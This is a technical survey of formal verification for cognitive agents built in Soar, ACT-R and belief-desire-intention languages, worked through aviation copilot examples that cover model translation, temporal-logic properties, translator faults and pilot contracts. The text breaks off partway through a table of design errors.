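# Making Verified Cognitive Agents Trustworthy: Scaling Verification, Handling Learning and Justifying Trust

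## Cognitive agents, model checking and the three problems

A cognitive agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using explicit rules, beliefs, goals or plans. Many such agents run on a cognitive architecture, a fixed program structure that supplies the memories, the decision cycle and the learning mechanisms, while the programmer supplies the knowledge for the task. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used architectures, and people have used them to build agents for robots, computer games, military simulations and psychology experiments. Because such an agent reasons by readable rules, an engineer can translate them into a mathematical model. A program called a model checker can then check whether the agent breaks a requirement in any situation the model can reach. Researchers have done this for small automated copilots, but it is much less clear how to do it for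 large agents or agents that learn, or when a successful check justifies letting an agent take part in a real flight.

### One decision of a copilot

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a copilot in Soar for short passenger flights over a city. The aircraft can get its position from GPS, Lidar (which measures distances with laser light) or an inertial measurement unit (which tracks the aircraft's own accelerations and turns). The GPS signal degrades between tall buildings, so the agent has to detect when the GPS position no longer matches the other two, establish the position without GPS, and tell the pilot, who accepts or rejects the finding. They ran the agent in a flight simulator, where a separate program computed the differences between the sensors and the agent reasoned about those differences instead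 of the raw signals.

A simplified version of this decision shows how a Soar agent works. Its working memory holds current information, such as sensor values, goals and intermediate results. Its skills are production rules, if-then rules whose conditions Soar matches against working memory and whose actions change that memory. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cycle that begins with input. In this example, a large difference between GPS and the other sensors arrives in working memory. All rules that match then fire in parallel. One adds the conclusion that the sensors disagree. That conclusion lets another rule match and propose the operator (candidate step) "warn the pilot", while a different rule proposes "continue monitoring". Further rules compare the proposals and record a preference for warning over monitoring. Once no more rules fire, a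 fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator. The application rules, which fire only after this selection, write the warning into an output buffer. Soar passes it to the display, and the next cycle starts, perhaps with the pilot's answer among the inputs.

A model of this cycle has to represent its memory correctly. Soar withdraws a proposal as soon as its conditions stop holding, so it drops "warn the pilot" from the candidates if the GPS recovers in time. But whatever an application rule has written to memory stays there, even after the conditions that led to it no longer hold. When the preferences do not determine a choice, Soar registers an impasse and opens a substate, a temporary workspace where it runs the same cycle to decide what to do next.

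### Soar, ACT-R and belief-desire-intention agents

According to Laird (2021), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Soar's developers aimed mainly to build general artificial agents, while ACT-R's aimed mainly to model human behaviour. Soar does not limit the number of items in working memory, and it spreads the knowledge about an operator over many rules that propose, evaluate and apply it.

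ACT-R restricts working memory to a fixed set of buffers, each holding at most one small record with named slots. ACT-R calls this record a chunk, while Soar uses that word for a rule the agent has learned. Only one rule fires at a time. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) gives the example of a child learning to count. The goal buffer holds the current number, and the retrieval buffer holds a remembered fact about which number follows it. A single rule writes the successor into the goal buffer and starts retrieving the next such fact from memory. If several rules match, ACT-R picks one by its utility, a number that changes with the rule's past success. A rule usually takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time to fire, a figure based on the timing of human decisions.

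Belief-desire-intention agents come from a tradition of programming languages and are not meant as models of how the human mind works. Their beliefs are the information they hold, which may be wrong or incomplete; their desires are long-term goals; their intentions are the goals they are actively pursuing. The programmer writes their plans. *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, gives the example of an agent that has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. It adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. A copilot programmed this way would have a plan for the event "GPS disagrees with the other sensors".

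### Model checking on four states

A model checker needs a set of states, the transitions between them, and a property to check. In its simplest form, the GPS decision has four states.

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The agent navigates by GPS, with no open question | Normal, Mismatch |
| Mismatch | The sensors disagree and the pilot does not know yet | Warned |
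| Warned | The pilot has the warning and has not answered | Warned, Switched, Normal |
| Switched | The agent navigates by Lidar and inertial unit | Switched |

The system moves from Warned to Switched if the pilot agrees, returns to Normal if the pilot rejects the warning, and stays in Warned as long as the pilot does not reply. A run is any endless path through the table. There are infinitely many runs, but an exhaustive check is possible because there are only four states and seven transitions. The checker starts at Normal, follows every transition, records each state it visits, and stops when it finds no new states.

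Properties use temporal logic, which adds to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about the course of a run. Take p and q to be statements that are true or false in each state:

- G p (always): p holds now and in every later state.
- F p (eventually): p holds now or in some later state.
- X p (next): p holds in the next state.
- p U q (until): q holds now or at some later point, and p holds in every state before that point.

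The requirement that the agent must not abandon GPS without the pilot's knowledge becomes G (Mismatch → X not Switched), which means that whenever the system is in Mismatch, the next state is not Switched. The table satisfies this requirement. If a programmer adds a rule that permits a direct transition from Mismatch to Switched, the checker reaches the violation in two steps and returns the run Normal, Mismatch, Switched. This run is called a counterexample, and the programmer can use it to locate the fault. A tester might never trigger the rule in a thousand simulated flights if it depended on a rare combination of inputs.

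This requirement is a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen, and a finite piece of a run is enough to prove a violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. One example is G (Warned → F (Switched or Normal)), which requires that every warning eventually gets an answer. It fails even without the hasty rule, because no rule in the table makes the pilot reply, so a run can go Normal, Mismatch, Warned, Warned, Warned and so on forever. No finite piece of that run could prove the violation, since the answer might still come, so the checker has to return a loop. The repair is an assumption about the pilot, outside the agent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues included in their model of the human-machine team the expectation that the pilot responds to such messages, and left late or missing answers to future work.

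A property can easily mean something other than its author intended. Someone who wants to say that the agent does not switch before it has warned might write "(not Switched) U Warned". The until operator also requires a warning at some point, so a flight on which the GPS works throughout violates this property.

### Why explicit reasoning attracts verifiers

For ordinary software, it is usually enough to know what the program does and when. Fisher and colleagues argue that when a program makes its own decisions, we should also ask why it made them, and that an agent's explicit beliefs and goals give us something definite to examine. A neural network can act just as autonomously, but the reasons for its actions remain opaque.

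Their practical argument is that the high-level decision-maker has far fewer states to check than the whole aircraft. An aircraft's motion is continuous and has infinitely many states, but the decision-maker seldom works with exact sensor values. It receives an alert that some threshold has or has not been crossed, and chooses among a few courses of action. Testing and control theory can cover the continuous motion, while the model checker verifies the discrete choices.

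Fisher and colleagues use the checker to verify the agent's choices but not their outcomes, because nobody can model the real world perfectly. A typical requirement is that if the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends φ. In their notation, with B for belief, I for intention and the operators above, this is B(φ → F bad) → G not I φ. An agent that satisfies this requirement may still cause an accident because its beliefs were false, but it will not knowingly choose a dangerous course. This separates faulty decisions from faulty information, which is useful after an accident and harder to do with a system whose reasons nobody can read. In their 2023 textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher apply the approach to satellites, unmanned aircraft and ethical decision-making, among other cases.

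Besides readable rules, a model checker needs a formal semantics, an exact definition of what each construct of the language does to the state of the program. Gwendolen, the belief-desire-intention language that Fisher and colleagues use, has one. Soar and ACT-R grew out of attempts to capture human thought, and formal semantics was not a priority for their designers. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020), a survey, finds that neither has a formal definition that verification tools could take as direct input, and describes the conversion as cumbersome and slow. *A Specification of the Soar Cognitive Architecture in Z* (1992) did cover the whole of Soar's sixth version in Z, a specification language based on set theory. However, it was written to clarify the definition of Soar and guide the programmers, and it stayed close to the implementation, at a level of detail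 that does not suit a model checker. For ACT-R, Gall and Frühwirth supplied a semantics in 2017 that leaves out timing and the choice between competing rules.

The psychological origins also shaped what counted as a correct program. *Patterns and Conflicts for the Specification and Verification of Cognitive Models* (Mili, MacKlem and colleagues, 2004) reported that developers validated cognitive models almost entirely by testing them against human performance. By that standard, a good model makes the same mistakes as people, at about the same rate. That is the wrong standard for a copilot, and Mili and colleagues proposed specifying the task separately from the human-like way of doing it, so that a verifier could at least prove that the model met the task specification.

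### Learn, verify, then run

An early attempt to combine the two fields ran into difficulties that researchers still face. In May 2016, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge, Carvalho and Davis, from the Florida Institute of Technology and the avionics company Rockwell Collins, presented a poster, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, at the High Confidence Software and Systems Conference in Annapolis. They wanted an automated pilot whose behaviour demonstrably follows the standards of the US aviation authority, and used cockpit checklists as their example.

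The team first encoded existing checklists as a graph in Soar. An offline agent explored the graph by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, and the system generated new Soar rules from the best path it found. The team then translated the rules for Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, and verified that the agent starts checking items within a certain number of execution steps, checks every item on the list, and completes the cycle within a given range of steps. Finally, an online agent used the verified rules. In Uppaal, A[] means "always", A<> means "eventually, on every run", and E<> is used to check whether some run reaches a given condition.

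Most importantly, the check came after the learning, so the proof applied to the rules that the online agent would use, for as long as those rules stayed the same. In the abstract, Bhattacharyya and his co-authors explained that they wanted a check at that point because the usual design methods for adaptive agents "fail to assure correctness of the adapted components" and cannot diagnose conflicts between rules, either at design time or after the agent has adapted. They also acknowledged difficulties in translating Soar to Uppaal, which had no easy counterpart for the way Soar binds variables and follows pointers while it runs.

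A checklist is an easy case because it has a fixed list of items and a clear end. The same poster also listed requirements that the pilot agent recover from unusual attitudes and lost communications, where each decision depends on many more facts about the aircraft. The poster's stated objective was to develop trust in intelligent systems, but its properties concerned the order and number of execution steps in a model. The problems of scale, learning and trust were thus all present in 2016.

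### The three problems

Model checking can exceed a computer's capacity because the number of conceivable states is the product of the numbers of values that the variables can take. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Three sensors with a hundred distinguishable readings each give a million combinations, and adding ten yes-or-no facts raises the total to more than a billion. The checker only has to visit the reachable states, but there can still be far too many to store or search. Because Soar's working memory is unlimited, the model may not even be finite until the verifier imposes a bound. The rule sets of real agents can also be large. Mili and colleagues put models of a single task at thousands of rules.

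The agent changes after the check. A successful check establishes that M(R), the model the verifier builds from a rule set R, satisfies a property φ. If the agent later learns a rule r, the aircraft flies with R ∪ {r}, and the old proof does not carry over to M(R ∪ {r}). Even one learned rule can break the property. For example, a copilot whose pilot has accepted the last fifty GPS warnings might learn to skip the warning and switch at once, which is the transition from Mismatch to Switched that broke the safety property above. A shift in a learned preference can also change the agent's behaviour without adding a rule, because it can change which operator the agent selects.

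A proof establishes that the model satisfies φ under certain assumptions about sensors, surroundings and pilot. Relying on the agent for a real decision also requires grounds to believe that the model matches the program on board, that φ captures what matters for the flight, and that the assumptions hold in the air. One assumption in the copilot scenario is that Lidar and the inertial unit stay reliable when GPS does not. If both were wrong but agreed with each other, the agent could satisfy every property in its specification while advising the pilot to ignore the one sensor that was right. The people in the cockpit may also trust the agent more or less than its trustworthiness warrants.

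## Translating a cognitive agent into a checkable model

Checking a model is useful only if the model can do everything the agent can do. Let Runs(A) be the set of runs that an agent A can produce, and Runs(M) the set of runs of its model M, both described in the same variables. If Runs(A) ⊆ Runs(M), a property that holds on every run of the model also holds on every run of the agent. If the model has extra runs, the checker may return a counterexample that the agent could never produce. Missing runs are worse, because the checker can report success even when one of them violates the property.

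Researchers have translated Soar and ACT-R rules into the input languages of existing model checkers. For belief-desire-intention agents, they have instead checked the interpreter while it runs the agent.

### From Soar rules to timed automata

An automatic translator from Soar to Uppaal existed by 2018, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention it as the forerunner of the translator they used for their urban copilot. The earlier translator's developers chose Uppaal over several other tools because it can represent time and displays readable counterexamples.

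Uppaal works on timed automata. A timed automaton is a graph of locations joined by edges, together with clocks that all run at the same speed. An edge can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the system can take the edge, and an update, which changes variables or resets clocks. A state is a pair (l, u) of a location and the current clock values. The system can let time pass, which leads to (l, u + d) for some delay d, or take an edge whose guard is true. Several automata can form a network and take edges together when one of them sends a signal.

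The translator first parses the Soar text and collects its variables. Soar stores information as a branching structure, so a value such as the airspeed sits several steps down from the agent's current state. The translator joins the names along that path into one variable name. It then builds one automaton for each rule, with two locations called Start and Run. The guard on the edge from Start to Run contains all the rule's conditions, and the update contains all the rule's actions. For example, the rule that initialises the agent fires when the state has no name and no superstate (the state above it in Soar's hierarchy). Its guard is therefore `state_name == nil and state_superstate == nil`, and its update writes "initialize" into the variable for the operator's name. A second edge leads back to Start, so that the rule can fire again.

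Such a network could let time pass without firing any rule, so the translator adds a scheduler, an automaton that broadcasts a signal called Run_Rule. Every rule automaton whose guard is true must move when the signal arrives. The scheduler then tests whether the agent has reached its goal, and repeats the broadcast if it has not.

### The engine-failure copilot

The developers tried this on an automated copilot for take-off in a large aircraft such as a Boeing 737. In a normal crew, one pilot flies while the other monitors the procedure and makes callouts, each of which starts the next step. The Soar agent took over the monitoring role, and the human pilot remained responsible for the flight.

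Before take-off the crew calculates V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can start to brake and still stop on the runway. If an engine fails between 80 knots and V1, the crew abandons the take-off. If it fails above V1, they continue and deal with the failure in the air. Fifteen Soar rules encoded the normal procedure and this contingency.

The team first ran the agent in the X-Plane flight simulator, which updated the aircraft's data every 200 milliseconds. The agent executed each rule within 100 milliseconds, and a speech program read its callouts aloud. The team injected engine faults at various times. For the formal check, they replaced the simulator with a small automaton that changed the airspeed at every step, and used Uppaal to check four properties.

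| Property | Requirement in words | What the formula tests |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Above 80 knots, the copilot calls "airspeed alive" | Whenever the airspeed equals 80, the agent eventually selects this callout |
| R2 | Every run leads to the "airspeed alive" call | On every run, the agent eventually selects this callout |
| R3 | Every run leads to the "rotate" call | On every run, the agent eventually selects this callout |
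| R4 | The copilot abandons the take-off if an engine fails below the threshold speed | Whenever the flag "abandon" is true, the rule for the abandon call eventually runs |

Two of these formulas check less than their wording suggests. R1 tests for an airspeed of exactly 80, so a model whose airspeed jumped from 79 to 81 would satisfy it without making any call. R4 applies only once the flag is raised, so it doesn't check whether the agent raises the flag for the right failure at the right speed, which is the harder part of the decision.

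R4 held on the engine-failure model. Uppaal stopped with an out-of-range error while checking the first three properties on the normal take-off model, and the developers traced this to the way the agent waited. Soar also registers an impasse when nothing changes from one cycle to the next. The developers considered the resulting substates unnecessary for such a simple procedure, so they had given the agent a counter that increased whenever there was nothing to do. This changed the memory on every cycle and prevented the impasse, but the counter had no upper limit. In the simulator, an event had always occurred before the counter grew too large, whereas Uppaal also explored runs in which no event occurred.

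The developers concluded that the copilot could, in some respects, time out during a quiet period. The check does not show how long that would take, because integers in Uppaal may have a different range from those on the aircraft. It found an unbounded variable that no simulated flight had exposed, even though the agent had only fifteen rules. The variable was there only because of a workaround.

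### From a Soar rule to a case statement

For the urban copilot, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a new translator that targets the model checker nuXmv, which represents sets of states as formulas. nuXmv also accepts integer and real variables, which suits an agent that compares throttle settings and altitudes. The translator's output is more compact because it has one module, in which a list of cases determines each variable's next value, instead of an automaton for every rule. The developers of the Uppaal translator had already considered merging their automata because the number was growing large.

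One of the rules Bhattacharyya and colleagues print is for take-off in an aircraft that can rise vertically. The rule proposes an operator called "takeoff" if the current state is also named "takeoff", the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. The translator replaces Soar's shorthand with full variable names and then rewrites the rule piece by piece.

| In the Soar rule | In the nuXmv model |
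|---|---|
| Condition `^name takeoff` | `state_name = takeoff` |
| Condition `^flight-mode vertical` | `state_flight-mode = vertical` |
| Condition that `^throttle` is below 0.9 | `state_io_throttle < 0.9` |
| No counterpart; Soar's own cycle determines when rules fire | `state = run` |
| Action: propose an operator named `takeoff` | The next value of `state_operator_name` is `takeoff` |
| No counterpart | `TRUE : state_operator_name` |

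The four tests in the right-hand column, joined by "and", form the condition of one case, and "takeoff" is its result. The last row is the default, which leaves the operator's name unchanged if no other case applies. nuXmv checks the cases from top to bottom and uses the first whose condition is true.

The entry `state = run` imitates Soar's cycle. The model alternates between a start state, in which it tests whether some operator's conditions hold, and a run state, in which it makes the changes. Each decision by the agent therefore takes two steps in the model. A requirement containing the "next" operator has to allow for this, or it will refer to a point halfway through the decision.

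The agent also had a fault in its throttle test. One condition covered values below 0.9 and another covered values above it, so neither applied at exactly 0.9. The throttle therefore went past its maximum of 1.0, and the team found the missing equals sign.

### ACT-R with its memory as automata

Psychologists have a different reason to check ACT-R models, which they use to test theories of how people solve a task. If a model contains a programming error, they may reject a correct theory or accept a wrong one. In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019) use Uppaal to look for such errors, including deadlocks, where no rule can fire although the task is unfinished.

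The checkable model has two parts. One set of automata represents the architecture and can be reused for any ACT-R model with the same modules. A second set represents the particular ACT-R model, with one automaton for each rule and one for each item in long-term memory. This makes the assumptions about the architecture visible in one place and lets a researcher change a retrieval time, for example, without changing the rules.

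The running example adds two numbers by counting. Its first rule applies when the goal buffer holds no sum yet. At the start of a cycle, the rule-selection automaton sends a signal, and each rule whose conditions hold marks itself as ready. The automaton then picks one of these rules, and Uppaal explores every possible pick. Once chosen, the first rule writes the first number into the sum, sets the count to zero and requests the fact that gives the next number. Each memory item compares itself with the request. If several match, one of them delivers its content after the retrieval time, and Uppaal again explores every possible pick. If none matches, the request fails after a fixed delay.

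This treatment of choice supports the inclusion Runs(A) ⊆ Runs(M) better than the ordered list of cases in the nuXmv model does. ACT-R chooses between rules by their utility and between memories by an activation value that rises with use. The model omits these numbers and permits every outcome they could produce. It may therefore contain runs that the real system would never take, but this treatment of choice does not exclude any run that the real system could take.

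The model does lose runs through another assumption, that memory is perfect. In ACT-R, a stored item cannot be retrieved if its activation is too low. In the timed automata, a stored item that matches is always available. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that the errors they find do not disappear once activation is taken into account, so they should be removed before attempting a more demanding analysis. That is a good reason to use the model to find errors, but not to prove that there are none, because a model without forgetting has no runs in which the agent fails to recall a warning it gave two minutes earlier. Those runs would matter for a copilot. Langenfeld and colleagues describe a small change to the memory automaton that would add sporadic forgetting.

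The number of memory automata also has to be fixed in advance, but the analysis can detect when there are too few, and the researcher can then raise the number and rerun it. They checked a published model of human spatial reasoning, with about 40 rules, and found no deadlock for any combination of two premises and a conclusion. They translated the rules by hand and left an automatic translator to future work, so any rule could contain a translation error.

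### Checking the program that runs the agent

Some of the researchers who now check belief-desire-intention agents also began with translation. They translated programs written in AgentSpeak, a belief-desire-intention language, into the input language of a model checker. The encoding was tedious and error-prone, the resulting models were hard to understand, and each further language would have needed its own encoding. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, therefore checked the interpreter itself.

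Dennis and colleagues started from Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs Java programs on a special virtual machine. Wherever a program could continue in more than one way, the machine tries one continuation, returns to the same point and tries the next. They wrote a library of Java classes, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, from which a programmer can assemble an interpreter for an agent language. Gwendolen is one of the languages with such an interpreter. Dennis and colleagues also extended the checker with a language for properties of agents, and called the result AJPF.

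The states that AJPF explores include the agent's beliefs, plans and intentions as Java objects. In one example, an agent has committed to cleaning, and its intention has two rows. The first is to go to room 1, provided that the agent believes the room is dirty, and the second is to vacuum room 1. If the agent does not believe that the room is dirty, a plan can replace both rows with a search for another dirty room. After each full reasoning cycle, the checker checks the state against the property. A property can refer to the agent's beliefs, goals, last action and intentions. In the property language, "the agent intends f" means exactly that f is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve f.

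This avoids the main risk of the Soar routes because nobody has to reproduce the reasoning cycle in a second language. If the same interpreter and agent program go on board, the checker has explored the code that will make the decisions. This is a strong reason to prefer the approach if the agent's language has not yet been chosen.

Some conversion is still needed. A parser loads the agent program into the Java classes, and the environment must also be a Java program, so a robot's real surroundings need an abstract substitute. The interpreter may also differ from the published definition of its language. For GOAL, another agent language, Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of the original semantics. They did not prove the two equivalent, though they thought the work would not be insurmountable. An engineer who wants to know what the on-board program does can accept this difference,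 because the checker explores the interpreter along with the program. It becomes a problem if the manufacturer later moves the agent to a faster interpreter, which may be an attractive option because the library's designers optimised it for checking rather than execution speed.

Dennis and colleagues conclude that AJPF could in principle check agent platforms that are written in Java but have no formal semantics. They expect practical trouble even with small programs, because such platforms lack the annotations the library uses to hide irrelevant details from the checker. The same method might work for Soar, since the 2018 copilot ran on a Java version of it, but it would face the same difficulty.

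Cerone defines a small language for human reasoning and behaviour, together with the cognitive architecture that gives the language its meaning. Formal analysis was one of the purposes from the start. This helps people who are writing a new model, but not those who already have a working agent in Soar.

### Where the Soar translations differ from Soar

The 2018 translator could create only two of Soar's twelve kinds of preference. It also could not handle attributes with several values or arithmetic in a rule's actions. The translator for nuXmv divides operators into only two groups, those with priority and those without. It puts the cases for operators with priority at the top of the list and the rest at the bottom.

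Two priority levels are too few to rank three actions. Suppose a copilot agent should rank warning the pilot above computing a new route, and computing a route above routine monitoring. Warning and routing would both get priority, so their order in the list would depend on which one the translator generated first. If that was routing, the model would compute a route when the real agent would issue a warning.

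Ties are more dangerous. Two rules may match when GPS disagrees with the other sensors, one proposing to warn the pilot and the other to switch to Lidar at once. If the programmer has declared the two operators equally good, Soar picks one at random. In the translated list of cases, whichever comes first always wins. If that is the warning, the checker confirms that the agent never switches without warning the pilot, but the agent on board switches without warning about half the time in this situation. The run that breaks the requirement is in Runs(A) but missing from Runs(M). nuXmv would allow a better translation, because the result of a case can be a set of values, all of which the checker explores. Langenfeld and colleagues treat ACT-R's choices this way, which increases the number of runs.

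Soar would withdraw the take-off proposal once the throttle reached 0.9, but in the printed case the default line keeps the operator's name as "takeoff" until some other case replaces it. Whether this difference matters depends on the other rules, so an engineer would have to check it for each agent.

All these differences come from storing the operator's name in a single variable, which cannot represent the point in Soar's cycle when several operators have been proposed and none has been selected. This does no harm for a checklist agent with one sensible action at any moment, but it matters for agents that have to weigh alternatives, which are the ones we would most want proofs about.

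### Properties that must fail

Bhattacharyya and colleagues published the errors they found during their project, two of which were in the translation. In one, the translator had included the superstate attribute in the model. The team decided that it did not belong there because, at the top level, it indicates only whether Soar has built its structure of states yet. The 2018 translator had used the same attribute on purpose, as the condition for initialising the agent. Leaving it out is reasonable for an agent without substates, but if an agent uses them, the attribute separates the top state from the temporary ones, and a model without it would mix them up.

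The other error was more serious. Variables in Soar have no declared type, so the translator has to work out from the rules whether each one is an integer, a real number or a name. It declared some variables as integers when the agent used them as real numbers. The team noticed because certain properties were proved immediately. In the case they describe, the air brake variable was declared with the wrong type, and as a result all the properties that should have failed were proved.

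A likely mechanism is that the model has no runs. A model satisfies a property if every one of its runs does. Suppose a rule sets the air brake to 0.5 but the declaration permits only whole numbers. No next state can satisfy both, so the model cannot continue. If this happens on every path, Runs(M) is empty, and "every run satisfies φ" is true for any φ and for its negation. The checker's answer is then correct but contains no information about the agent.

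The team caught the error because they had some properties that they expected to fail. A verifier can include such properties deliberately, starting with G false, which no run can satisfy. If the checker proves it, the model has no runs, and every other result is worthless. For each rule r, the verifier can add the claim that r never fires. A counterexample shows how r can fire, and a proof means that it cannot fire in the model. For a requirement of the form G (p → q), the claim G not p should also fail, since otherwise the requirement holds only because p never occurs. This check would have exposed a version of R1 in which the airspeed skips the value 80.

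Damaging the agent on purpose is also a useful test. If the verifier deletes the rule that warns the pilot and the checker still proves that the pilot always gets a warning, either the property or the translation is wrong.

Checking the claims about individual rules adds fifteen checks for a fifteen-rule agent, and a script can generate them. An engineer can also use each counterexample to test the translator, by feeding its inputs to the real Soar agent and comparing the contents of memory after every decision. These checks are good at finding models that have no runs or far too few, but less good at finding one missing run among many. In the tie between warning and switching, for example, the switching rule could pass its check by firing in some other situation, even though the model omitted the dangerous choice.

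### What a proof of the translator would need

The algorithm for the 2018 translator includes a line stating that the traces of the generated automaton contain all the behaviours the Soar rule can show. This is the inclusion Runs(A) ⊆ Runs(M) for a single rule. The developers stated that the algorithm ensures this inclusion but did not prove it.

A proof would first define when a Soar memory w corresponds to a state v of the model, for instance when each variable in v has the value that w holds at the matching place. It would then show that the initial memory corresponds to the initial state, and that whenever w corresponds to v and Soar can move from w to w′ in one decision, the model can move from v, in one or more steps, to some v′ that corresponds to w′. By induction, every run of the agent then has a counterpart in the model. For the existing translators, the theorem is false for Soar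 programs in general, because the model has only one variable for proposed operators, so a memory with two of them corresponds to no state. The theorem could be true for a restricted class of agents. Writing down that restriction would already be useful, because a tool could then reject any agent outside it.

The proof also needs a mathematical definition of "Soar can move from w to w′". Timed automata have such a definition, but Soar's behaviour is defined by the program that implements it, and the 1992 specification in Z describes the sixth version. A verifier would have to write a new definition, at least for the restricted class, and then give reasons to believe that it matches the implementation. Proving the match from the source code would be a very large project. The realistic alternative is to run many agents under both the definition and the implementation and compare their memories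 after each decision, in which case the proof about the translator would depend on tests of Soar.

ACT-R is in a somewhat better position because Gall and Frühwirth have defined a semantics for it (journal version 2018). They kept it abstract because ACT-R has many implementations and extensions, each with its own technical peculiarities. A refined version, closer to the running system, has been proved sound with respect to the abstract one. The semantics gives a fixed definition to which one could relate a set of timed automata. Langenfeld and colleagues describe such a relation, in which one step of an abstract semantics corresponds to a series of steps in Uppaal, but they do not prove it.

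The natural tool for this work is a proof assistant, a program in which a person constructs a proof and a small trusted core checks every step. *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) formalises the agent language GOAL in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, in about 2,400 lines. An agent's state is a pair (Σ, Γ) of beliefs and goals. The beliefs must be consistent, and the agent may not have a goal it believes it has already achieved. Each action a has a specification of the form {φ} a {ψ}, meaning that if φ holds before a, then ψ holds afterwards.

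One of the theorems shows why this can replace a search through the states. It concerns the claim that once φ is true, it stays true unless ψ becomes true. Jensen proves that this claim holds for an agent exactly when each of its actions b satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}. The verifier can therefore check the actions one at a time, however many states there are. Jensen's example is an agent that fetches a block. The proof that it succeeds has five steps, one for each action: enter the room, go to the block, pick it up, return, and put it down. Even so, the example took about 1,100 more lines, and Jensen found such proofs tedious to do by hand.

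The framework covers single agents and propositional logic, which can express "the agent holds a block" but not a general statement about all blocks. More importantly for translation, the machine-checked part begins only after the GOAL program code has been converted into a logical model. Jensen had outlined a mechanical method for this conversion in earlier work, and simplified the example from a real program. Still, the work shows that one can define an agent language inside a proof assistant and prove general theorems about it. A verified Soar translator would need the same for Soar's decision cycle, and then a formal definition of the translator itself.

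A shared definition for several architectures would spread the work of such a proof across them. The Agent Infrastructure Layer already does something similar for belief-desire-intention languages, whose interpreters share one set of Java classes. For Soar and ACT-R, the obvious candidate is the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus among researchers about what an architecture for humanlike thinking must contain. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2025 conference paper by Ganeriwala, Matsumuro, Ritter and Bhattacharyya, *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, so at least one group is working on verification with the Common Model.

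*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the Common Model as having a working memory that connects the other modules, two long-term memories that hold skills and facts, and sixteen assumptions about how the parts work. One assumption is that modules work in parallel while behaviour proceeds one decision at a time. A translator could use this structure as a common skeleton, much as Langenfeld and colleagues keep the architecture's automata separate from those of the rules.

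The Common Model of Cognition falls short as the reference for a proof. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) calls it "abstract, radically incomplete, and not directly executable". It is intentionally incomplete, because it includes only what its contributors agree is necessary. The errors in the Soar translations concerned finer details than the model covers, such as what happens in a tie, when a proposal lapses and whether a number is whole. Soar and ACT-R choose between competing steps differently, so a common definition would have to leave that choice open or add a separate account for each architecture. The same group has added another target with a 2026 translation from Soar to the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Each new target needs its own correctness argument, but if someone wrote a definition of Soar, all of the targets could use it.

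## Stating the requirements, the environment and the human's part

A model checker can only check a model against the properties someone has written. Even a perfect translation of a copilot into a model is of little use if the properties leave out something that matters in the cockpit, or the modeled sensors and pilot behave better than real ones. For their urban copilot, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote down what they expected of the agent and the pilot, and their published errors show how hard this is.

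### Two scenarios and the habits of a good crew

The first of their two scenarios is the GPS failure between tall buildings, which the agent notices before the pilot does. In the second, the pilot is preparing to land and is the first to notice a damaged vehicle on the landing pad. The pilot calls off the landing, which brings up a checklist for rerouting. The agent reminds the pilot that GPS is unreliable, calculates routes to other landing sites and presents the best one with its reasons. The pilot accepts it, or asks for the alternatives and picks one.

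The requirements came from crew resource management, the training in collaboration that two-pilot airline crews receive. It teaches crew members to wait for an acknowledgement, so that each knows the other has received the information. It also teaches that the pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but has the final say. The agent must therefore tell the pilot about an unreliable sensor, wait for the pilot's decision, and leave the active sensor alone if the pilot disagrees.

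### Contracts for the agent and the pilot

The researchers described the aircraft and its crew in AADL, a standard language for the architecture of embedded systems. The description has components for the agent, the pilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects when the aircraft has landed. A tool called AGREE attaches a contract to each component, pairing an assumption about the component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. AGREE proves properties of the whole system from the contracts alone, which also helps when systems are large.

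In these contracts, a sensor is "reliable" if the position it reports is within a horizontal and a vertical threshold of the position reported by at least one other sensor. The thresholds depend on the height above ground. Since agreement is mutual, there can never be exactly one reliable sensor, and AGREE proved for each of the three sensors that it is never the only reliable one. The definition measures agreement, not accuracy, so two sensors with the same error both count as reliable.

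The agent's main guarantee determines which sensor is active at each time step. If the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable, and the agent recommended another one at the previous step, the recommended sensor becomes active. Otherwise the active sensor stays the same. The pilot's guarantee is that the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" at a given step if and only if the sensor was unreliable one step earlier.

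From these guarantees, AGREE proved that an unreliable sensor can be active only in three cases: the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. Suppose GPS was active and unreliable one step ago, when a reliable alternative was available, and is still active and unreliable now. By the pilot's guarantee, the pilot has now answered the warning. If the pilot had agreed, the agent would have switched to the recommended sensor, which must be reliable. GPS is still active, so the pilot must have disagreed.

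### Seven errors in the design and the requirements

Apart from the two translation errors, Bhattacharyya and colleagues list seven errors that they found through formal verification and simulation.

| Where the error was | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent design | The agent had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because the interface program was handling it |
| Agent design | The agent had no rule for the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
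| Agent design | The agent did not reset the "abort landing" flag after dealing with the abort |
| Agent design | The throttle test left out the value 0.9 |
| Agent design | The agent did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it |
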